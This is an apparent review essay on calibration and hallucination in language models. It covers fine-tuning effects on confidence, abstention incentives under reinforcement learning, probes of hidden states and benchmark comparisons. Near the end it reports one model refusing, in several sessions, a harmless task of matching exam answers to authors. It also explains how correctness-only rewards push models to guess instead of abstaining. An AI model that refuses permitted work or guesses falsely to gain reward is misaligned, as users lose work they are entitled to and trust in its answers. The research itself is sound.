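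In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions and content moderation. They measured confidence as the probability of the token that gives the final decision. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's results on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning.

| | Accuracy | ECE |
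|---|---|---|
| Before | 80.5% | 0.168 |
| After SFT | 81.3% | 0.060 |
| After GRPO | 83.8% | 0.148 |

This comparison has a serious confound, because the SFT model answered immediately and the GRPO model reasoned first. After reasoning, the decision token mostly copies the reasoning's conclusion, so its probability is a poor indicator of whether that conclusion is right. Yaldiz and colleagues also took 64 samples per question from the untrained models, and the decision token had a probability above 0.99 at least 94% of the time. When they replaced the reasoning with reasoning for a different answer, the decision changed in 92–100% of cases and still had a probability close to 1.

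The GRPO model's high confidence could therefore come from measuring confidence after the model has reasoned, rather than from the training method. A fairer test would have both models reason first, or have both answer immediately. The study also used only 500 training examples per task and chose the best version of each model by its results on the test set, which makes the exact figures less reliable.

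Their own remedy trains the decision token directly, towards full confidence when the answer is right and towards equal probabilities for all the options when it is wrong. It trains the rest of the response with GRPO. On CommonsenseQA, this reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's ECE from 0.148 to 0.106, while accuracy fell from 83.8% to 82.4%.

Log loss can explain both the claim that SFT calibrates and the finding that SFT on familiar facts inflates confidence, which seem to contradict each other. The loss is lowest when a model's confidence matches how often its answers agree with the training targets. If a model answers with 97% confidence but agrees with the targets 80% of the time, training pushes its confidence down towards 80%. If it already knows every target, or has memorised them all over repeated passes, the agreement is 100%, and training pushes its confidence towards 100%.

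The starting models and the data fit this explanation. Both studies began with overconfident models that had already been post-trained, so SFT could reduce their excess confidence. Xie and colleagues also trained the model on judgements of its own answers. In the Tülu series, where SFT made confident errors more common, training started from a well-calibrated base model and used general instructions.

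SFT therefore helps calibration when the training targets contain enough disagreement with the model, or explicit examples of accurate confidence, and when training stops before the model memorises the targets. A reward for correctness contains no such targets. But RLCR, DCPO and CREDO all use reinforcement learning, so the content of the training signal seems to matter more than the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning.

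### Reasoning training and abstention

RLVR can also increase false answers by making a model less willing to abstain. When only correctness is rewarded, "I don't know" gets a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer. If one of the other seven responses in its group is right, the abstention scores −0.38 and becomes less likely. If none is right, it scores 0. Because an abstention never gets a positive score, this reward can't directly encourage it.

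Tests of existing models also suggest this, though they don't isolate the cause. Damani and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark on which further training for reasoning often made models worse at abstaining. They also cite work by Yao and others that found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models, particularly when the reward covers only correctness.

The blog post *Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?* discusses an early example from 2025, in which OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini declined fewer questions than their predecessors o1 and o3-mini, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. The post doubts that reasoning was the cause, because GPT-4o, which wasn't designed for complex reasoning, showed a similar change. That is a fair objection to blaming reasoning itself, but a reward that gives nothing for abstaining encourages guessing whether or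 not the model reasons first.

RLCR doesn't remove this incentive. If a model has a 5% chance of being right, answering with a stated confidence of 5% has an expected reward of 0.0025, while an abstention scored as a wrong answer with 0% confidence has a reward of zero. The model would still give a false answer 95% of the time, but with a warning that the answer is probably wrong.

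## Whether a fine-tuned model can still recognise its own errors

A model can learn to flag its likely errors only if something inside it differs between wrong and right answers. An overconfident model can still have such a difference. If a model gave all its right answers 99% confidence and all its wrong ones 95%, it would be overconfident, but a user could find every error with a cutoff of 97%. Fine-tuning would hide these errors only if it removed the difference between the two figures.

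### The same answer from two speakers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They took exam questions with four options and presented each option twice, once as the model's own reply and once as part of the user's message. Each time, they asked six instruction-tuned models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, how confident they were that the option was correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the option appeared as the model's own reply, as mentioned earlier. Correctness can't explain the difference, because the options were the same in both cases.

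With phrases, the effect was 46 points for Qwen3 30B but under 3 for Llama 3.1 70B. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 8 to 22 points depending on the method. The bias also appeared on open-ended questions.

The researchers inserted all four options as the model's "own" answers, so many were ones the model would not have chosen. The prompts also differed slightly, with "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of attribution than about how a model judges an answer it has just produced.

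Exactly one of the four options is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the answers were presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model about it. The table averages the results over the six models.

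| | Base model | Tuned, own answer | Tuned, user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| ECE, percentages | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| ECE, phrases | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Brier score, P(True) | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Brier score, percentages | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Brier score, phrases | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Reframing the answer removed 29% to 52% of the calibration error without retraining, but the Brier scores are less encouraging. Giving every option 25% confidence without reading it scores 0.19. On average, the reframed answers beat this only with phrases, and only because the two Qwen3 models scored about 0.06, which is surprisingly good for models that answered 73% and 83% of the questions correctly. The other four models averaged 0.24.

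Reframing worked more clearly for Llama 3.1 70B. With P(True), it cut the tuned model's ECE from 0.11 to 0.02 and its Brier score from 0.18 to 0.12, close to the base model's 0.10. The tuned model could still distinguish many right options from wrong ones, but attributing the answer to the model hid some of this ability. The base version of Gemma 3 4B also had an ECE of 0.02, but its Brier score was 0.19, no better than assigning 25% to every option. Like model A in the first section, it was well calibrated but almost useless for finding errors.

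Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also separated the effect of instruction tuning from that of the chat format, using the probabilities of the answer letters. Expected calibration error averaged 0.06 for base models, 0.19 for tuned models without the chat format and 0.22 with it. The change in the weights accounts for about 83% of the increase. In Huang and colleagues' count of confident errors, only 15–51% of the increase remained without the chat format. Average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, so calibration worsened even though the models made fewer mistakes.

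### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

A model might be trained more directly to recognise its errors. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model made its prediction before answering, and was trained to match the probability that its original version gave to the right option. Training adjusted a small set of added weights and a probe, a simple formula that converts the network's internal state into a single number. The test questions covered topics absent from the training set.

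The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73. Some of this gain may come from the change of measure, because the 0.04 is based on a number the model wrote and the 0.73 on the probe.

Yax and colleagues then checked whether the predictions followed accuracy or only the consistency of the model's answers, which they defined as

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives one of four options 97% and each of the others 1%. Its accuracy by this definition is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if another option is right. Consistency is 0.88 in both cases, so it can't be used to detect an error that the model would make almost every time.

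On medical questions, Qwen3.5 9B's predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). They were far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option. They also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, though actual accuracy often did. On arithmetic, the predictions matched accuracy almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99.

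The arithmetic test problems closely resembled the training problems, which probably explains the difference. When Yax and colleagues gave science and medical questions to the models trained on arithmetic, the predictions followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across all the datasets, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely the predictions followed consistency. The models seem to have learned a general ability to estimate how consistent their answers are, and a narrower ability to recognise the kinds of question they get right. The general ability appeared early in training and the narrower one later.

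Yax and colleagues suggest that a model's consistent errors may be undetectable from inside the model, because it can learn a falsehood from its training text as firmly as a truth. Their results support only the weaker conclusion that this kind of training didn't reveal a general signal of correctness. The models were small and made their predictions before answering, so the experiment doesn't rule out a signal that appears only in larger models or once an answer has begun.

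### Errors that repeat

Asking the same question several times and comparing the answers has the same weakness. Suppose a model repeats all of its right answers and a share s of its wrong ones, while its remaining wrong answers vary. Each repeated error ties with every right answer, so

AUROC = 1 − s/2

Agreement between samples has an AUROC of 0.75 if the model repeats half of its errors, and 0.55 if it repeats 90% of them. A rise in repeated errors could therefore explain why the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.78 for Huang and colleagues' base models but 0.51 for the tuned ones.

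Recent models also repeat their errors. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on 456 questions that depended on a definition missing from the prompt. Disagreement across ten samples and stated confidence both had an AUROC of 0.62. For common words with a new meaning, the figures were 0.56 and 0.46. The model probably applied the usual meaning each time, so its answers did not vary.

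A fine-tuned model's probabilities can still help identify its errors on some questions. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) measured the probabilities that DeepSeek-v3.2 gave to its chosen options on 12,032 exam questions. They averaged 0.55 when the model was right and 0.25 when it was wrong.

What users see may contain much less information. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found that a language model Apple deploys on its devices stated an average confidence of about 99%, which left little room to distinguish one answer from another. A classifier using only features visible to users, such as the wording, separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.55. Response length worked moderately well on mathematics, at 0.68, but not on factual questions, at 0.51, possibly because a long solution can indicate a hard problem, whereas a false name needn't be longer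 than a true one.

### Teaching a model to report uncertainty

Consistency across samples is still useful when many of a model's errors vary from one sample to the next. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) used it to teach OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state their confidence. They sampled ten answers to each training question, took the most common one and recorded how many samples agreed with it. They calculated how often answers with that level of agreement were right. For example, if answers that appear in nine of ten samples are right 60% of the time, the model learns to state a confidence of about 0.60 for such an answer.

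The table gives results for GPT-4.1-mini after training on three subjects together.

| Test | In training? | AUROC, before → after | ECE, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic questions | Yes | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.61 → 0.04 |
| Grade-school mathematics | Yes | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.75 → 0.06 |
| Trivia | Yes | 0.75 → 0.86 | 0.42 → 0.08 |
| Common misconceptions | No | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.18 |
| Medicine | No | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.23 → 0.18 |
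| Law | No | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.33 → 0.20 |

Accuracy hardly changed, because the training answers were the model's own most common ones, whether right or wrong. The higher AUROC therefore reflects better confidence judgements, which is strong evidence that fine-tuning can improve these judgements without changing how often a model is wrong. But the gains were much smaller on new subjects, and calibration on common misconceptions got worse.

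Steyvers and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1-mini to report the raw share of agreeing samples, without adjusting it for accuracy. AUROC was about the same as with the adjusted targets, but ECE was 0.27 higher on average. So the model learned to rank answers from consistency, and the known answers mainly corrected the scale of its confidence. This method can't teach a model to recognise an error it repeats, because every answer with ten agreeing samples gets nearly the same target confidence, whether it is right or wrong.

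Learning to express confidence in one way also didn't reliably help with another. Steyvers and colleagues trained some models to choose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly, and others to state a numerical confidence for a single answer. Neither kind of training improved performance on the other task. Training on both tasks raised AUROC on the new subjects by a further 0.03 in both models, but it left Llama worse at choosing between questions than training on that task alone did. If both skills drew on a single internal measure of certainty, improving one should have improved the other more.

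### What probes find in hidden states

A model may contain more information about its errors than its output shows. At each layer, a transformer represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on the hidden states of answers they have marked right or wrong, then test whether it detects errors in new answers.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on the tokens that state the answer and detected errors better than existing methods. However, the probes generalised only between tasks that required similar skills, which is evidence against a universal internal marker of truth. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, tested two open models and confirmed part of the earlier evidence for truth-related signals, but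 found it hard to extend the results to text that the models had generated themselves.

A probe can also succeed by detecting hard questions instead of wrong answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested for this in models that pass their hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions based on question difficulty and easily computed signals such as token confidence. But they still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty can't do.

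In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned about the subject. A model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because its training text often mentions him and the city together. The same association helps it answer correctly that he studied there, so the right and wrong answers may have similar hidden states.

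To find such errors, they asked Llama 3 8B 12,293 factual questions and blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the answer. They called an error "associated" if this changed the model's output probabilities more than it did for the average right answer. The model gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 other errors. The table shows how well four signals separated each kind of error from right answers.

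| AUROC | Associated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the final token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |

Associated errors made up 16% of all errors but about 29% of errors on the most popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views. People probably ask about popular subjects more often, so these errors may matter more in practice than their overall share suggests.

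Cheang and colleagues also trained the model to refuse questions it had got wrong. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors, along with correct answers it was meant to keep giving, the model refused 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated errors. But it refused only 28% of the questions that had produced associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. Training directly on associated errors raised the refusal rate for those questions only to 33%.

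The method may exaggerate the similarity, because it selects errors that depend on the subject at least as much as a typical right answer does. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for attention, but other tests that altered the hidden states directly gave the same pattern. An AUROC of 0.69 also means that associated errors leave some internal trace, though token probability did not reveal it at all.

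A refusal can be easier to detect than an error. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), refusals formed a separate cluster in a late layer, although the different kinds of response were still heavily mixed halfway through the network. Refusals also had high token probabilities, since a model can predict the words "I don't know" with high confidence. A probe that detects refusals may therefore not detect wrong answers.

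### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Models sometimes make errors even though they can produce the right answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) described such errors made with high certainty, and Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) studied them further in *HACK*. They found questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then added harmless text to the prompt and collected the errors that followed. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

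Between 9% and 43% of the errors models made on questions they could answer had high certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure. These percentages don't describe hallucinations in general, because they exclude errors on questions the model couldn't answer. Simhi and colleagues set the threshold for high certainty separately for each model, at the value that best separated its right answers from its errors, rather than at a fixed value such as 0.95.

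Instruction tuning made Mistral more certain of its errors. About 20% of the base model's errors had a certainty of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned model's had a certainty of at least 0.9. But tuning didn't consistently put more errors above the threshold that best separated each model's errors from its right answers. With certainty measured by token probability, the share of errors above that threshold rose from 17.6% to 22.4% on trivia questions but fell from 39.6% to 28.7% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

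Simhi and colleagues steered the model to check that it had the right answers available. They calculated the average difference between the hidden states of right answers and those of errors, then added it to the model's hidden states as it answered. This corrected 13–21% of errors on trivia questions the model could answer, compared with 5–7% of errors on questions it had consistently failed.

Methods that abstain when certainty is low did well on errors in general but much worse on high-certainty ones. Probes on hidden states did almost as well on high-certainty errors as on errors in general. Training a probe on more high-certainty errors improved it further, and it beat the existing methods by 1–5%. The probes therefore find a useful signal, but these results average over base and tuned models, so they don't show whether tuning weakened it.

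Recovering the right answer is harder than detecting the error. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports that on about 7% of questions, a model's internal scores ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate, yet the model was extremely unlikely to produce it. In one case, the right answer didn't appear in 1,000 attempts.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for the point at which the right answer loses to a wrong one. In eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, they measured the logit of the right answer's first token minus the logit of its strongest competitor. This margin is negative when the model prefers a wrong token.

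In a substantial share of failures, the middle layers favoured the right token over those of up to eight similar answers, but the final margin was still negative. One reason is that common tokens start with an advantage that the evidence for a rarer name must overcome. Ruscio and Thompson then raised the model's support for the right token to the level typical of its successful answers. In most models, this made the right token rank first in the majority of failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong.

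In both studies, the researchers supplied the right answer to look for it inside the model. A user doesn't have that answer, so its presence in the model isn't enough by itself to detect the error.

### Separate features for uncertainty and error

Probes show that hidden states contain information about errors, but they don't show whether that information is distinct from the model's uncertainty. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) investigates this using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The paper cites earlier work by Ferrando and others, who used sparse autoencoders to find features in Gemma 2 for recognising familiar people and things. Changing those features could cause or suppress hallucinations. Such features could help a model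 decline questions about unknown people, but they wouldn't prevent the error about Obama's birthplace, because the subject is familiar and only the fact is wrong.

Patel and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B multiple-choice exam questions. They called a feature an uncertainty feature if it was more active on uncertain right answers than on confident right ones, and an incorrectness feature if it was more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right ones. In Llama, 700 features were only uncertainty features, 255 were only incorrectness features, and 102 were both.

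Switching off a single uncertainty feature lowered Llama's accuracy by as much as 10 points, while switching off a single incorrectness feature usually had almost no effect. Switching off 55 of the mixed features together raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and reduced the average entropy of the answer probabilities from 0.82 to 0.21.

Removing a few dozen features probably made the model more overconfident, although Patel and colleagues present the change as an improvement. If entropy were the same on every question and the other three options shared the remaining probability equally, confidence in the top option would have risen from about 75% to 96%. Accuracy rose by only 1 point.

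The evidence for separate features is less firm. The main analysis compared only the most confident quarter of answers with the least confident quarter. When Patel and colleagues split all the answers at the median confidence instead, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features kept that label, and most of the others became mixed. The features they used to predict correctness were also mixed. Three of these features predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.79, and using them to decide when to abstain raised accuracy from 62% to 81% while the model still answered 53% of the questions. Llama's hidden states therefore helped to identify its errors, but through features that also reflected its uncertainty.

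## How current models score on errors and confidence

Researchers can retrain small open models and measure how errors and confidence change, but outsiders can only test the finished versions of most leading commercial models. Those tests show that models with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in how often they answer wrongly instead of abstaining, and that models with similar rates of false answers can differ greatly in confidence. But outsiders can't tell from these tests which stage of training caused the differences.

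### Accuracy and hallucination on AA-Omniscience

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, v1.1, which has 3,000 questions. This version drops questions that had become too easy, corrects faulty ones and adds new ones, so its scores can't be compared with earlier scores. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

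As explained earlier, the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model doesn't get right. The benchmark also reports accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The hallucination rate therefore follows from these two figures:

hallucination rate = (accuracy − net score) / (100 − accuracy)

In late 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first for both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). These scores imply that it was wrong on about 12% of questions and had a hallucination rate of about 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium reasoning setting, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and was wrong on fewer than 5% of questions. Its net score was not among the top three, so it was at most 64 and its accuracy was at most about 66%.

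The better choice depends on how serious an error is. The net score subtracts 1 point per error, which favours Fable 5.2. With a penalty of 3 points, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 36 = 43, and Carbon would score higher if it answered at least half the questions correctly.

A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. The small model LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest rate, at 8%, and a model that abstained on every question would have a rate of 0%. Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate a weight of 5% in its overall index of model ability.

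Net scores have improved quickly since Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, when leading models scored only slightly above 0. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 on the same version, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. Despite their similar net scores, Fable 5.1 was right on 67% of questions and wrong on about 24%, while Astra was right on at most 65% and wrong on at most about 21%.

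### Pairs of models with similar accuracy

Models with almost the same accuracy on the original version of the benchmark had very different hallucination rates. The figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 come from Jackson and colleagues, those for the two Gemini models from a later Artificial Analysis leaderboard, and those for GPT-5.5 from another it published in 2026.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Hallucination rate |
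|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 4% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |

For the last three models, the hallucination rates follow from rounded accuracies and net scores, so they could be off by about 3 points.

The share of questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro withheld or only partly answered was 19 percentage points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's. Withholding Gemini 3 Pro's answers at random would have lowered accuracy by about 11 points, but accuracy fell by only 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have withheld mostly answers that would have been wrong, which would require some ability to recognise its likely errors. Or it may have learned enough new facts to make up for the right answers it withheld. Telling both models to guess on every question, as Kalai and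 colleagues did with GPT-5-mini, would help distinguish these explanations.

OpenAI's models show a similar change. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The number of wrong answers therefore fell by more than 45%.

These pairs show that a model's knowledge and its tendency to guess can vary independently. They don't show whether the same is true of overconfidence, because the benchmark doesn't measure confidence. Suppose two models have the same knowledge and the same well-calibrated confidence, but one answers whenever it is at least 10% confident and the other only when it is at least 60% confident. The first will have a much higher hallucination rate, though neither is overconfident. A fall in the hallucination rate could therefore mean that a model has become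 better at judging its answers, or only that it requires more confidence before answering.

Outsiders also can't tell from these pairs which stage of training caused the differences. Successive models from one company may differ in size, pretraining data, fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning before each answer. Huang and colleagues could compare checkpoints from each stage of Tülu 3's training. By contrast, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed even the model's size, and Google didn't disclose the architecture or training methods of Gemini 3 Pro.

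### Measuring false answers and calibration in the same models

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) measured both false answers and confidence. The researchers gave 14 models 3,000 questions chosen to be impossible or very hard for them to answer. The questions were divided equally among invented people and things, events after the model's training data ended, very obscure facts, and documents with the answer blacked out. After each response, the researchers asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

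Each model has three scores from 0 to 1. Restraint is the share of responses that abstain or hedge, and resistance to hallucination is the share that avoid an unhedged false answer. Calibration is 1 minus the ECE of the unhedged answers. Resistance exceeds restraint only by the share of unhedged correct answers. Such answers were rare on these questions, so the two scores had a correlation of 0.99 and are effectively one measure here. The table shows six of the models.

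| | Restraint | Resistance to hallucination | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini was badly overconfident, but much less so than the older GPT-4o mini, even though it gave almost as many false answers. Each model gave an unhedged answer to about 72% of the questions, and only 10–12% of those answers were right. If both models were overconfident at every level of confidence, their average confidence in these answers was about 49% for GPT-5.4-mini and about 79% for GPT-4o mini.

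Across all 14 models, the correlation between restraint and calibration was only 0.33. The 95% interval runs from −0.20 to 0.67, so the sample is too small to establish that the two are independent.

Şenol and colleagues also checked whether models abstained because information was missing. When they restored the blacked-out text in 259 of the documents, the models answered 99.2% of the questions correctly, so they hadn't abstained earlier out of a general habit of refusing. But models that abstained on blacked-out documents didn't reliably abstain on other questions. Amazon's Nova Pro, for example, ranked first on blacked-out documents and tenth on invented people and things.

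The main weakness is the fixed rules that sorted the responses. Two people checked 560 responses and agreed closely with each other, but compared with the human labels, the rules scored restraint 14 points too low and resistance 15 points too low. The restraint error was about 12 points smaller for the Claude models. This difference exaggerated their lead, though they still took the top four places under the human labels. The rules also classified 23% of the responses that people judged cautious as plain answers, which affects calibration. If GPT-5.4-mini hedged in words that the rules missed, this error could explain part of its advantage over GPT-4o mini.

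The researchers also tested only models that could answer without a separate reasoning stage. The results therefore don't cover several newer models or the high-reasoning settings used for many of the AA-Omniscience scores.

### Confidence when models check for hallucinations

In October 2026, *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with five decision models, which choose from a fixed set of verdicts and return a probability for each. The models checked 9,852 items from six datasets for errors such as false facts, claims not found in a source text, contradictions and violated instructions. The results measure how well the models judge text they didn't write, rather than how well they recall facts.

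GPT-6 Sol gave at least 0.9 confidence to 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts contained 69% of its errors. On average, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 16 points. Its confidence still carried some information, because the 12% of verdicts below 0.9 contained 31% of the errors, making them about 3.3 times as likely to be wrong as the others.

Cloudflare's decision model, clef, gave at least 0.9 confidence to only 25% of its verdicts, and these contained 10% of its errors. Its other verdicts were about 3 times as likely to be wrong. At this cutoff, confidence separated right from wrong verdicts about equally well in clef and GPT-6 Sol, although GPT-6 Sol expressed high confidence far more often. GPT-6 Sol was more overconfident than clef, but it was also more accurate on all five types of error when the study weighted texts with and without the error equally.

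A single overconfidence figure for a model can be misleading, because overconfidence also varies with the dataset. In a comparison limited to the five decision models, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the model explained 15%. One of the five, GPT-6 Luna, was overconfident by 18 points on average but by 31 points when it compared a text with its source.

The comparison with GPT-6 Sol is also imperfect because that model wrote its own probability estimates, while the decision models returned a probability for each verdict. The researchers tried only one prompt per task, and two of the five error types each came from a single dataset.

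Overconfident scores were still useful for choosing which items to recheck. On three of the five error types, the researchers sent the best decision model's least confident items to another decision model, which raised accuracy by 1.9 to 3.3 points. They sent a fixed share of the items rather than every item below a confidence threshold, so the method depended on the ranking of the scores, not their calibration.

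### A small test of stated confidence

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, found that confidence scores were much less useful. Lee had six models match three short exam answers about happiness to a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man, and rate their confidence in each match. Lee chose texts that contradict common expectations, so the teenager's answer was the most formal. Random guessing would get one-third of the matches right.

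| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0.02 |

The accuracy and confidence figures come from the basic prompt, while the correlations combine four versions of it. Only Claude Fable 5 was significantly more confident when it was right, but its confidence explained only about 1% of the variation in correctness, and it was underconfident by 27 points. In three models, confidence tended to be higher on wrong matches. GPT-5.6 Sol resembles the hypothetical model A, because its average confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly but didn't help identify its errors.

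The study scored 3,225 responses from 1,075 sessions, all about the same three texts, so the correlations mostly reflect how a model's confidence differs between texts. A model that reports higher confidence on the one text it gets wrong will have a negative correlation here, even if its confidence is useful on other questions. Each model's confidence also varied little, with a standard deviation of 5 to 13 points. Lee presents the work as a case study and warns against treating its accuracy figures as general error rates.

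GPT-5.6 Sol also declined to match the texts in 15 sessions, sometimes explaining that an anonymous text doesn't reliably reveal its author's age or gender. Twelve of these refusals came when the prompt described the texts as coming from a community-college exam. On AA-Omniscience, the same model gave a wrong answer to 92% of the questions it didn't get right, so how often it abstains seems to depend heavily on the task.
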